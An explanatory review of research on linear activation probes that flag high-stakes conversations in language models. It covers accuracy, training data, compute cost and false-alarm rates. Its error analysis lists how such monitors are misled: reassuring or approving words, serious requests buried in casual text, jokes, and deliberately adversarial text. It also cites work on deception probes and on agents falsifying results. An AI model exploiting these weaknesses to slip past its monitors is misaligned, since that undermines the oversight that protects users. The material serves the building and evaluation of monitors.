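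The remaining possible cause is the probes themselves. The direction that best separates GPT-4o's messages at layer 31 may work poorly for posts about depression, in which almost everything sounds distressed. Finetuning can correct for this because it changes the whole model, while a probe can use only the unchanged model's activations. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple test would be to train a probe on labelled mental health posts. If it did well, that would show that the activations contain the necessary information and that the problem is the direction learned from synthetic data.

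The weakness matters because a person in distress is one of the main cases a stakes probe is supposed to catch. The mean of 0.916 may not apply to the users of a counselling service.

### Results from a second team

A second team (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) used the same six datasets in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They mainly studied requests about chemical and biological weapons, but also trained probes for high stakes on three smaller models. Their probes combine activations from all layers and use the outputs of the attention blocks (the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) instead of the residual stream.

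They report a stricter measure called log-space AUROC. It is roughly the average true positive rate as the false positive rate goes from 0.1 to 10 per cent on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as the step from 1 to 10. A classifier that guesses at random gets about 2 per cent. The figures are therefore not comparable with ordinary AUROC. For attention probes they are:

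| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 75% | 72% | 82% |
| Aya Redteaming | 28% | 31% | 38% |
| ToolACE | 49% | 55% | 53% |
| MT Samples | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Mental Health | 78% | 78% | 74% |
| MTS Dialog | 98% | 99% | 98% |

On this measure, the probes do best on the medical datasets for all three models, so their success there does not depend on Llama-3.3-70B or on the choice of layer 31. They do worst on the harmful requests in Aya Redteaming, which fits the doubts about that dataset's labels.

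The table is less informative about ToolACE and Mental Health, because one of the papers has probably swapped the two datasets. McKenzie and colleagues list 734 test examples for ToolACE and 540 for Mental Health, while He and colleagues give the same numbers the other way round. If the mistake is in the later paper and extends to its results, Mental Health is the dataset with scores around 50 per cent, which would match the earlier finding. If not, these probes did fairly well on the Mental Health posts and poorly on tool use.

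The scores are also doubtful evidence of how well probes transfer from synthetic data. The team trained on 9,908 examples, which is exactly the total of the 8,000 synthetic examples and the 1,908 development examples. So the probes were probably trained on texts from four of the six datasets, including both medical ones. That would help explain why their mean ordinary AUROC, about 0.96 for the team's own type of probe, is higher than 0.916 even though the models are much smaller.

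### Comparison with other classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues tried several word-based classifiers, and the best of them did far worse than the attention probe on these datasets. That classifier combines word frequencies weighted by rarity (TF-IDF) with a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes. Versions with plain word counts or logistic regression did worse.

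Even so, the comparison somewhat favors the probe. A word classifier can't use "infarction" if only "heart attack" appeared in its training data, so some of the probe's advantage comes from its broader vocabulary.

Small language models make a fairer comparison because they also recognize synonyms. McKenzie and colleagues built finetuned monitors by replacing the last layer of a language model with a classifier and training the whole model on the synthetic data. They also built prompted monitors by describing the task in the prompt, with no training.

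The team compared the probabilities each prompted model assigned to two fixed answers, one for high stakes and one for low, because a model asked to write its own answer might refuse to discuss a harmful conversation. The score is the high-stakes answer's share of the two probabilities combined. If that answer is 7.4 times as probable as the other, the score is 7.4/8.4 ≈ 0.88. The team tried four prompt templates and chose one for each model using the development examples.

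The probes beat all the monitors with 1 billion parameters and both the prompted and finetuned versions of Gemma-3-12B. (Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google.) A finetuned Llama-3.1-8B and prompted versions of Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B did better than the probes. The team says that a more thorough search for good training settings might have changed this order. On the development examples from ToolACE, changing one setting raised the finetuned Gemma-3-12B's AUROC from below 0.7 to about 0.9.

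The team also trained probes on two smaller models. The prompted scores need some care, because the paper gives two different figures for two of the models and does not explain the difference:

| Model | Probe | Prompted, lower figure | Prompted, higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.916 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.970 |

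Probes don't need a very large model. Going from 70 billion parameters to 8 billion lowers AUROC by only 0.029, and Gemma-3-27B performs about as well as Llama-3.3-70B.

Prompted Llama-3.3-70B does better than the probe, but it is unclear by how much. The probe puts about 8 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, while the prompted model gets either 7 or 3 wrong, depending on which figure is used.

Whether probing works better than prompting for Llama-3.1-8B depends on which figure is used. McKenzie and colleagues use the lower figure when they suggest that probes may be particularly valuable for smaller models. With the higher figure, prompting works better than probing at all three model sizes. The gap is smallest for the 8-billion-parameter model with either figure, so the suggestion may still be right, but it is uncertain whether the probe beats prompting for that model.

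When a prompted model judges stakes more accurately than a probe on the same model's activations, the probe fails to detect something that the model can work out. The prompted model processes the text after being asked about the stakes, whereas the probe uses activations that the model computed to reply to the user. Those activations may not contain a complete judgement of the stakes.

Letting the models reason in writing before answering did not consistently help. It raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.970 to 0.928. Claude Sonnet 4, a more advanced model from Anthropic, reached 0.960 with reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues think the more advanced models may have fallen short of the best prompted score partly because they interpret "high-stakes" differently. If so, all of these scores would be limited as measures of judgement, because a monitor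 with better judgement than GPT-4o would lose points wherever the two disagreed.

The monitor that He and colleagues finetuned from Llama-3.1-8B also beat probes on the same model. It averaged 74 per cent in log-space AUROC over the six datasets, compared with about 70 per cent for the attention probe.

### Adding examples from the deployment setting

An operator usually knows where a probe will run and can label a few conversations from there. McKenzie and colleagues tested how much such samples help, using the four datasets with development examples. They took a probe trained on synthetic data and trained it further on a small sample from one dataset, with half the examples high-stakes. They then tested it on other examples from that dataset, and repeated the process five times for each sample size.

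In their blog post, McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 samples raise the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 and 256 raise it to more than 0.97, which means that wrongly ordered pairs fall from about 9 in 100 to fewer than 3. With 256 samples, the probe beats every baseline, including prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

The starting figure is puzzling, because the paper reports a mean above 0.95 for the attention probe on the development examples from the same four datasets. The probe did improve, but the exact size of the gain is therefore uncertain. The comparison with the baselines is also somewhat unfair, because the team did not finetune any language model on the deployment samples. With that finetuning, a monitor like Llama-3.1-8B might have gained at least as much as the probe.

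With few deployment samples, a probe trained first on synthetic data did far better than one trained on the deployment samples alone, and it still did somewhat better with 256 samples. Training on synthetic data first and deployment samples afterwards worked slightly better than mixing them, even when the team included each deployment sample five times to give it more influence.

The probe may learn from the extra samples to recognise the same kind of stakes in a new style of text, such as a surgeon's calm report. It may also learn a shortcut that works only in one dataset, for example that reports from a certain department are usually high-stakes. Both would raise the score on that dataset, so a higher score is not evidence that the probe has become better at detecting stakes in general. The shortcut may be fine for an operator who monitors only one hospital, at least until the hospital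 changes its report format.

The probes did worst on the Mental Health dataset, so it is the obvious place to use this method. The team did not try it there because the dataset has no development examples.

### What a probe costs to run

The estimate that a probe needs a million times less computation than a monitor with 8 billion parameters starts from the rule of thumb that a language model needs two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The monitor therefore needs 2 × 8 billion = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. McKenzie and colleagues also include a term for attention that grows with the square of the conversation's length, but for a 300-token conversation it adds only about half a per cent.

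The attention probe multiplies each token's 8,192 numbers by two directions. The team counts this as 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token, and

1.6 × 10¹⁰ / 16,384 ≈ 980,000,

or about a million to one. This count treats a multiplication and an addition as one operation for the probe but as two for the language model. With the same rule for both, the probe needs 32,768 operations and the ratio is about 490,000 to one. The difference has no practical importance.

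The amount of computation depends far more on whether the activations are already available. The calculation assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already processing the conversation to reply. If it has to process the conversation only for the probe, that takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, almost nine times as many as the 8-billion-parameter monitor. So the probe saves money for a company that runs its own chatbot, but not for a customer who receives only text from somebody else's model.

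The ratio also makes the saving look bigger than it is in an operator's budget. If the chatbot needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, an 8-billion-parameter monitor adds about 11 per cent to the computation, and the probe adds almost nothing. Using the probe instead of the monitor therefore saves about a tenth of the total computing cost. That is a lot of money for a large service, but perhaps not for a small clinic that worries about missing a dangerous dose.

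Prompting Llama-3.3-70B about every conversation would roughly double the computation if the model had to read the whole text again. McKenzie and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation in its original format and asking about the stakes at the end, so that the model could reuse its earlier computation. A 30-token question would then take 30 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 4.2 × 10¹² operations, slightly fewer than an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs to read a 300-token conversation. The team did not test how well this works. If it keeps most of the prompted model's accuracy, it would be a strong alternative to the smaller monitors, though it would still take far more computation than a probe.

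A probe can also select conversations for a larger classifier. McKenzie and colleagues ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With 1,000 conversations and a limit of 200, the language model would receive those ranked 401st to 600th. Running the finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on only 40 per cent of the conversations in this way matched its performance alone on all of them. The median is a sensible place to find doubtful cases in these tests because half of the examples are high-stakes. If only 50 of the 1,000 conversations were high-stakes, nearly all those near the median would be routine, and the doubtful cases would be much closer to the top of the ranking. The team does not recommend the median rule for real deployments, where it expects a high probe score to trigger further checks.

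## Experiments on how much and what kind of synthetic data is needed

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on 8,000 synthetic messages. Later experiments suggest that a probe trained on a few hundred examples can detect high-stakes situations almost as well, as long as the examples come from a prompt that describes the conversations the probe will monitor, or from several language models instead of one.

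### Variation in wording

McKenzie's team found that probes trained on messages in one language, length, tone or style were about as accurate on the others. Having the same mix of tones in the high- and low-stakes messages seems to matter much more than the number of tones. A probe may also need far fewer than 8,000 examples, since one trained only on the Hindi messages uses less than a seventh of the data.

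In experiments that varied the size of the training set, the mean probe did best with few examples, while the attention and softmax probes needed a minimum amount of data to reach their best scores. The attention probe may start more slowly because it has to learn two directions instead of one. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since the softmax probe also starts slowly and learns only one direction.

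### Learning curves for three concepts

Checkervarty studied quantity more systematically by plotting learning curves, which show how a probe's score rises with the number of training examples. The study covers three concepts: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply is harmful, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. It tests the high-stakes probes on four of the six test sets from the earlier study (Anthropic HH-RLHF, MT Samples, MTS Dialog and ToolACE). It uses four more test sets for harmfulness and six for instruction following.

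Four language models, from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Nvidia, each wrote 600 examples per concept from each of two prompts. The general prompt defines the concept, gives one example and asks for new and diverse two-message conversations. The detailed prompt also describes the kinds of conversation in the test sets. For the high-stakes concept, the test sets contain chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and records of a model using tools.

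Checkervarty then trained softmax probes on 10 to 590 of these examples, usually with eight random draws at each size. The main results are for layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B. The table gives the range of mean AUROC across the four models that generated the examples. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on examples from the test distributions.

| Concept | Prompt | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | Ceiling |
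|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | General | 0.71–0.77 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.84–0.90 | 0.98 |
| High stakes | Detailed | 0.78–0.82 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | General | 0.70–0.77 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | At least 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | Detailed | 0.60–0.67 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | At least 0.98 |
| Instruction following | General | 0.55–0.57 | 0.55–0.78 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.98 |
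| Instruction following | Detailed | 0.57–0.62 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.98 |

With the detailed prompt, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowers a high-stakes probe's score by at most 0.024 and an instruction probe's by 0.08 to 0.21. A stricter standard treats performance as level once doubling the data adds no more than 0.01. High-stakes probes need 110 to 170 examples to meet it, and instruction probes need at least 350.

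For high stakes, describing the test conversations in the prompt that generates the training data helps more than adding examples. Probes trained on 80 examples from this detailed prompt beat probes trained on 590 from the general one, whichever model wrote the examples. With the general prompt, extra examples can even lower the score. The probe trained on examples by Llama-3.3-70B peaks at 0.867 with 170 examples and falls to 0.842 with 590, perhaps because it increasingly learns that model's writing habits.

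These scores are somewhat optimistic for two reasons. First, the detailed prompt draws on knowledge of how the test sets were built. A hospital could describe its own chatbot's conversations about as well, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would find that harder. Second, Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by checking it against labelled examples from the same sources as the test sets (1,908 examples for high stakes), which an operator with only synthetic data could not do.

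Synthetic examples are nevertheless at least as useful as real ones up to about a hundred examples, after which real ones work better. A high-stakes probe trained on examples from the test sets' own sources scores 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.90 with 80 and 0.96 with 590. With synthetic examples from the detailed prompt, the average scores at the same sizes are 0.80, 0.92 and 0.93. An operator who can label several hundred real conversations should therefore probably do so, but loses little by generating examples if only a few dozen can be labelled.

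### Why tool use stays behind

Scores for high stakes differ widely between the test sets, which the means don't show. With 590 examples from the detailed prompt, the probes average 0.97 on Anthropic HH-RLHF, 0.98 on MT Samples and 0.96 on MTS Dialog, but only 0.82 on ToolACE. More examples hardly help on ToolACE, where the score was already 0.80 with 80 examples.

The activations contain more information about the ToolACE labels than this. The ceiling of 0.981 is an average over the four test sets, and the scores on the other three cannot exceed 1, so the ceiling for ToolACE is at least 4 × 0.981 − 3 ≈ 0.92. A probe can therefore learn to predict these labels well from ToolACE records, but not from the synthetic examples.

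Errors in GPT-4o's labels may be part of the reason. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, rejected about a fifth of the contested ToolACE labels when Checkervarty had it audit them. If GPT-4o made the same mistake consistently, a probe trained on ToolACE would learn to repeat it, while one trained on other texts would not and would score lower partly because it classified the samples more accurately.

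A better description also helps. Claude Opus 5 read the ToolACE conversations and wrote five prompts for generating similar ones. Probes trained on the results levelled off at between 0.74 and 0.91, depending on the prompt. Because the prompts drew on the test conversations, 0.91 is not a fair estimate of what an operator could achieve in advance. The spread does show that the wording of the prompt matters a lot, even when adding more examples makes almost no difference.

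### The half-gain size

To compare learning curves that start and end at different scores, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*m*/*n*)^*k*),

where *A*(*n*) is the AUROC after *n* examples, *L* is the score at the bottom of the curve, *U* is the level it approaches, and *k* controls its steepness. The number *m* is the half-gain size. When *n* = *m*, the denominator is 2, so the probe has made half of its total gain.

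The median half-gain size *m*, the number of examples needed for half of the total gain, is 22 for high stakes, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. Suppose two curves start at 0.5, approach 0.95 and have *k* = 1. After 80 examples, the curve with *m* = 22 has made 80/102, or 78 per cent, of its gain and reached 0.85. The curve with *m* = 164 has made 33 per cent of its gain and reached 0.65, and it needs about 600 examples to make 78 per cent.

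The half-gain size depends mainly on what the probe monitors. Differences between concepts and test sets account for 42 to 45 per cent of the variance in its logarithm. The generating model, the monitored model and the prompt together account for less than 10 per cent, so switching generators is unlikely to make an instruction probe as quick to train as a stakes probe.

The individual estimates of *m* are very rough. For a third of the curves that rise, the 95 per cent interval spans more than a factor of ten. The medians are more reliable because they summarise many curves, and the gap between 22 and 164 is large.

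### Why kinds of stakes can replace one another

Instruction probes might need more data simply because their tests cover six kinds of conversation, while the other probes' tests cover four. To examine this, Checkervarty trained three probes for each test set: one only on examples of that test set's own kind, one on the whole mixture, and one on the mixture without that kind. In a separate transfer test, a probe was trained on one kind and scored on the other kinds from the same source, either generated or real.

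| Concept | Source of examples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, whole mixture | Share of gain left without own kind | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | Generated | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful reply | Real | 9 | 20 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction following | Generated | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |
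| Instruction following | Real | 17 | 75 | 51% | 0.59 |

(These half-gain sizes are smaller than the earlier medians partly because the training sets here start at two examples instead of ten. The "real" examples include ToolACE, which is machine-written but not by any of the four generators.)

A single kind of instruction following is only slightly harder for a probe to learn than a single kind of stakes, but the difference is large when the kinds are mixed. Suppose a training set has 60 examples, divided equally among six kinds. If every kind helps with every other, all 60 examples help the probe on each test set, but if none does, only 10 help and the developer needs six times as much data for the same result.

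The high-stakes concept is close to the first case, and instruction following is close to the second. On generated examples, the mixed half-gain size for instruction following is about ten times that of the other two concepts, while its own-kind size is 1.6 times as large. The remaining factor of about six arises because examples of one kind do not replace examples of another.

Failures to follow an instruction have little in common. A model may refuse a harmless question, contradict a document the user supplied, or answer the user's previous question again. A probe can learn to recognise refusals from phrases such as "I can't help with that", but this won't help it detect a fluent answer that contradicts a document. Probes trained on refusals from the real data performed near chance on all the other kinds of failure.

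A doctor's conversation with a patient who has metastatic cancer and an agent's tornado warning look just as different on the surface. By one geometric measure, the kinds of stakes are also as distinct in the activations as the kinds of instruction following. But somebody could be badly hurt in both cases, and the probe can apparently use this. It may also be using the alarming language the texts share. The transfer test can't distinguish these explanations, since either would let one kind of stakes replace another.

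The 0.98 for high stakes applies only to transfer between generated kinds of text, so it needs more careful reading than the other figures. Transfer between real kinds scored 0.87, and probes trained on one generated kind scored only 0.80 on the real test sets. At these scores, the probe puts 2, 13 and 20 out of 100 pairs in the wrong order, respectively. Some of the near-perfect transfer between generated kinds probably comes from patterns in the generator's writing that are the same whether it writes a clinical note or a tool call.

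Leaving out one of the four kinds of data lowers performance only a little, but training on a single generated kind lowers it a lot, to 0.80, compared with 0.93 or more for the full mixture. Checkervarty's conclusion that variety is nearly redundant for high stakes because one kind covers the rest is therefore stronger than the figures support. The loss from leaving out one kind also depends on which kind is left out. Without the tool-use examples, the probe keeps only about 68 per cent of its gain on ToolACE. It loses nothing on MTS Dialog when the kind matching that dataset is left out, which is less surprising because the clinical documents are also medical.

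The four test sets also leave out the Mental Health posts. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues did worst on these posts, even though they were trained on messages covering dozens of topics. Training on other kinds of conversation may well not prepare a probe for posts by people in distress, so a counselling service should not assume that examples about finance and surgery will be enough.

### Estimating how much to generate

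Because the transfer test needs only generated examples, an operator can run it before seeing any real conversations. Checkervarty proposes estimating how many mixed examples it takes to replace one example of a test set's own kind with the formula

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*),

where *K* is the number of kinds and *T* is the transfer AUROC. With perfect transfer, *T* = 1 and *R* = 1, so a mixed example is as good as one of the right kind. If transfer is at chance, *T* = 0.5 and *R* = *K*, so only one mixed example in *K* helps.

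For generated high-stakes examples, *K* = 4 and *T* = 0.98 give *R* = 1.12. Multiplying *R* by the own-kind half-gain size of 7 gives about 8 examples, which agrees with the measured value. For instruction following, *K* = 6 and *T* = 0.80 give *R* = 3. Multiplying this by the own-kind half-gain size of 11 gives 33 examples, but the measured value is 117.

The formula comes within a factor of two of the measured *R* on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples, but on only 8 of 13 with generated ones. For instruction following, the generated kinds resemble one another too much, so the formula underestimates how many training examples an operator needs. It is useful for telling whether a concept needs tens of examples or hundreds, but operators should use considerably more than it predicts.

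### Several writers instead of one

Combining examples from several generators also helps stakes probes considerably. Checkervarty combined sets of 50 examples, one from each of the four generators, all written from the general prompt. As the number of generators rose from one to four, the mean AUROC for high stakes rose from 0.838 to 0.939. The combined set of 200 examples beat 590 examples from any single generator with the same prompt. It also matched the detailed prompt, even though the general prompt doesn't describe the test conversations.

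A likely reason for this is that each model signals stakes in its own way. One may fill its high-stakes examples with the word "critical" while another writes them in long, formal sentences. A probe trained on both can rely less on either pattern. The size of the set cannot explain the result, because single-generator curves barely rise after 200 examples. If differences between models are the reason, McKenzie and colleagues might have improved their probes by using several models to write the messages instead of only GPT-4o.

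Combining examples from several generators made almost no difference for harmful replies. For instruction following, the combined examples did worse than Llama-3.3-70B's alone on four of the six test sets. The advice to use several generators may therefore not extend beyond high-stakes situations.

Other ways of improving the data helped less. Checkervarty had language models write examples meant to fool a probe, added the successful ones to the training data and retrained the probe. Ten rounds raised the high-stakes score from 0.85 to 0.90 when the models had a description of the test conversations, still below the score from the best prompted set. Removing the examples that were easiest for a bag-of-words classifier from these adversarial training sets had no measurable effect, which casts some doubt on how much McKenzie's team gained from a similar filter.

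### How far the numbers carry over

The study is a preprint by an independent researcher. It ranks only three concepts and uses one linear probe design throughout. Its high-stakes labels are those GPT-4o gave in the earlier study, excluding examples in the middle of the scale. Eighty examples may therefore be enough to learn what GPT-4o considers clearly high-stakes, but learning to rank borderline cases could take many more.

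The ranking held on three smaller models (Qwen3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-3.2-1B). On all three, high-stakes probes trained on 110 examples scored within 0.04 of those trained on 590. But ten of the eighteen learning curves for the smaller models were still rising at 590 examples, compared with two of twelve for Gemma-3-27B. An operator using a different model should treat the figure of 80 as a starting point and plot a learning curve for that model.

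### Where synthetic training works less well

Synthetic data probably suits high-stakes probes well, because stakes depend mainly on the situation. It matters little whether the monitored model or another model wrote the text about a child and a sedative. Off-policy data, meaning training text that the monitored model did not write, is harder to use for concepts that concern the model's own behaviour, such as deception. A reply that another model wrote to imitate deception may produce different activations from a reply that is really deceptive.

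Kirch, Dower and colleagues studied this problem in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (2026). According to Checkervarty, they found that the effect of the generation method "varies greatly by behaviour". The method matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response, and less for those recognisable from its surface form. They also concluded that closing the gap between domains may require much more diverse training data. Both findings fit the contrast between stakes and instruction following, where the same words can correctly answer one request but not another.

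*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on machine-written reasoning about dilemmas and tested them on 35 real cases. The probes transferred only partially. They could not predict the label before the model began to reason, and could do so only as the decision took shape in the reasoning. A stakes probe has an easier task in this respect, because the user's message often reveals the stakes before the model writes anything.

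Variety in the training data matters more for several other concepts than it does for stakes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes that scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks failed badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. When the training data covered more styles, the probes averaged about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. The stakes probes, by contrast, worked on new tones and styles after training on only one, although GPT-4o wrote all the texts in that test.

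Deception may also consist of several things that a single probe cannot cover well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes aimed at 16 types of deception on synthetic examples of each type. The probe for the matching type beat a general baseline for 12 of the 16 types, but ranked among the best three probes for only eight. Labelling the types separately therefore helped, but the labels did not reliably indicate which training data would work best.

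Transfer can also fail almost completely. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that probes trained on four compliance datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.55 on seven safety benchmarks, barely above chance. Probes trained on the safety benchmarks and tested on the compliance datasets had a mean of 0.48. They scored about 0.3 on finance and law, so they usually ranked a positive example below a negative one. The corresponding AUROC for real kinds of high-stakes conversation is 0.87.

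The synthetic stakes data also vary little in length, with messages of at most about 200 words. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks needed both a suitable architecture and diverse training data to generalise broadly. Their ordinary attention probe missed 88 per cent of attacks embedded in very long prompts, and training on long prompts reduced this to about 1 per cent.

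## Typical errors and the problem of false alarms

A stakes probe with a high AUROC still makes mistakes, especially on certain kinds of text. McKenzie and colleagues looked for these texts by writing difficult prompts by hand and examining the probes' errors on the test datasets. They give examples but no figures on how common each error is.

| Kind of text | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless message with an alarming word | Someone collects a food delivery through the emergency exit | False alarm |
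| Serious message with a reassuring word | A dangerous injury called a "minor wound" | Score too low |
| Crime described in approving language | "Responsible money laundering" | Score too low |
| Serious request inside casual text | A Barcelona itinerary, followed by instructions for harassing people | Score too low |
| Very short post | "What's the schedule?" | False alarm |
| Stakes that depend on the deployment | A stock price for a financial technology company | Miss |

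### Alarming and reassuring words

In the food delivery example, the writer asks whether using the emergency exit was very wrong. The probe classifies the message as high-stakes, but switches to low-stakes when only the word "emergency" is removed, so that word must be responsible for the high-stakes classification.

A single word can have this effect because a short message has few other tokens to outweigh it. Suppose a message has 20 tokens, "emergency" has a token score of 6, and the other 19 average −0.2. With plain averaging, the pooled score is (6 − 3.8)/20 = 0.11, or a probability of 0.53. Without "emergency", the pooled score is −0.2 and the probability is 0.45, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

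The high token score probably comes from the training data, where "emergency" was a strong sign of high stakes and "minor" of low stakes. People who call a problem minor in GPT-4o's messages are presumably right most of the time, but real patients are often wrong. For example, a man on blood thinners may write that he had a minor bump on the head yesterday and has been vomiting since. The word "minor" could lower the message's score even though his symptoms are alarming.

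An attention probe can also give too much weight to the wrong words. In one of the team's examples, the probe classifies a request about a signal jammer as low-stakes because most of the weight goes to "research" and "purposes", even though "jammer" has a high token score. The probe may misclassify "responsible money laundering" for the same reason. The same error could also occur in cases that don't involve misuse, such as a hospital memo that describes a tenfold overdose as a "learning opportunity".

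### Jokes and buried remarks

The probe sometimes gives a serious message a lower score because it contains humour. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the monitored model may misinterpret the writer's meaning, in which case its activations would give any probe the wrong information. The training data could also be the cause, since the team never asked GPT-4o for funny messages and the probe had few if any high-stakes jokes to learn from. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

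A probe that averages token scores can miss a serious remark inside casual text, because the casual tokens lower the average. Suppose a traveller writes 180 tokens about hotels, with an average score of −1, and 20 tokens about chest pain, with an average score of 3. The remark about chest pain alone would get a high-stakes probability of 0.95. Averaged over the whole message, the score is (60 − 180)/200 = −0.6, and the probability is only 0.35.

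An attention probe could in principle put most of its weight on the 20 important tokens. But each training message came from a single situation, so the training data had few examples of one serious sentence among unrelated ones. Max pooling would avoid the dilution but make the probe more sensitive to stray words such as "emergency".

### Short posts and missing context

The Mental Health dataset contains very short posts such as "What's the schedule?", which the probes often flag. Chance variation in the token scores hardly averages out over so few tokens. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.2 over 100 tokens and 1 over four. The training data also included no messages this short, as the shortest were about 20 words long.

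An operator who chose not to score very short messages would miss emergencies such as "He's not breathing." It would be better to score these messages together with the rest of the conversation, if there is one.

McKenzie and colleagues also list false alarms on longer posts about depression, some of which mention suicidal thoughts alongside polite or hopeful remarks. If these are false alarms, GPT-4o must have rated the posts low-stakes, and the probe's answer is easier to defend than the label. But the team may have meant misses, since hopeful remarks should lower the probe's score. They conclude from the poor results on this dataset that the probes did not reliably learn what high stakes look like in it.

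In the stock price example, looking up a price is routine, but the stakes are high if a trading firm relies on the answer to buy and sell in real time. ToolACE contains many cases in which the stakes depend on deployment details that the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) omits, and the probes miss many of these cases.

Even if nothing in the text shows that the stakes are high, the operator knows who uses the system and can, for instance, lower the probe's threshold for trading firms. Saying in the system prompt what the system is used for might also help, though the team did not test this.

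Several of the published examples involve harmful requests, which a misuse filter might catch anyway. In high-stakes situations without misuse, the most worrying errors come from understatement and from missing information about the deployment, since no misuse filter would catch them. The errors on posts about depression matter for the same reason.

These errors occur on ordinary text or on a few handwritten prompts. Blandfort and Graham found that text written to mislead a stakes probe often does, even when the probe's mean AUROC is 0.91.

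### What a 1 per cent false positive rate means in practice

Moving the threshold can reduce misses only by increasing false alarms, and vice versa. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the best probe detects 43 per cent of high-stakes cases and the best language-model baseline detects 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues found that, at this false positive rate, the probes' detection rate was low on every test set except MT Samples.

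Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are high-stakes, and the probe performs as it did in the tests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 high-stakes conversations | 430 | 570 |
| 99,000 low-stakes conversations | 990 | 98,010 |

Only 430 of the 1,420 alarms, about 30 per cent, are correct. The best language-model baseline would be only slightly better, with 550 of its 1,540 alarms correct, or 36 per cent. The probe's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.43 per cent for half of its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate.

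The test results look much better because the test sets are balanced between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. With 500 of each, the same probe would raise 215 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 98 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Balancing the classes doesn't distort the true and false positive rates, but it hides how many false alarms even a low false positive rate produces when most conversations are low-stakes.

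Removing ambiguous cases affects the rates, because the 1 per cent false-alarm rate applies only to conversations that GPT-4o labelled clearly low-stakes. Suppose 9,000 of the 99,000 are in the middle, and the probe flags 10 per cent of those. That adds 900 alarms to the 900 from the other 90,000 conversations, and the share of correct alarms falls to about 19 per cent. Some of the extra alarms may be useful, such as one about a tenant who wants to withhold his rent, but someone still has to check them.

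McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could serve as the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users. They consider false positive rates of 20 to 40 per cent reasonable if an alarm only triggers further analysis, and the probes detect substantially more high-stakes conversations at those rates. In the example, a rate of 20 per cent means 19,800 false alarms. This would overwhelm a team of human reviewers, but a language model could check the flagged conversations and would read only about a fifth of the total. The language model could not catch any high-stakes conversation that the probe missed.

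How many false alarms an operator can tolerate therefore depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the reply, 990 people with harmless questions get no answer. If it only adds a reminder to check the figures, they get their answers with a reminder they didn't need. High-stakes situations that don't involve misuse mostly call for something like the reminder, so stakes probes can probably operate at higher false positive rates than misuse filters.

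Probes for properties other than stakes also show a gap between AUROC and detection at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents that has an AUROC of 0.979 but detects only 18.9 per cent of cases at a 1 per cent false positive rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) finds that detecting 90 per cent of errors in tool calls results in a false positive rate of about 34 per cent on models with 70 billion parameters, and a higher rate on smaller models.

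### Requiring evidence from more than one place

Preventing single words from deciding the result could reduce false alarms. He and colleagues designed a probe to do this. It averages the token scores in every stretch of 16 consecutive tokens, then averages the eight highest-scoring stretches. Training also penalizes uneven scores within a harmless text, which discourages isolated peaks.

This helps very little on the high-stakes datasets. The table shows log-space AUROC, which emphasises false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent, averaged over the six datasets.

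| Probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probe (eight stretches, with penalty) | 66.5% | 67.2% | 67.9% |
| Earlier probe with 16-token stretches | 65.9% | 65.7% | 68.2% |
| Attention probe | 69.7% | 69.6% | 72.3% |

He and colleagues report small gains of 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points over the earlier probe on all three models, but their results for the individual datasets average to a small loss on Gemma-2-9B.

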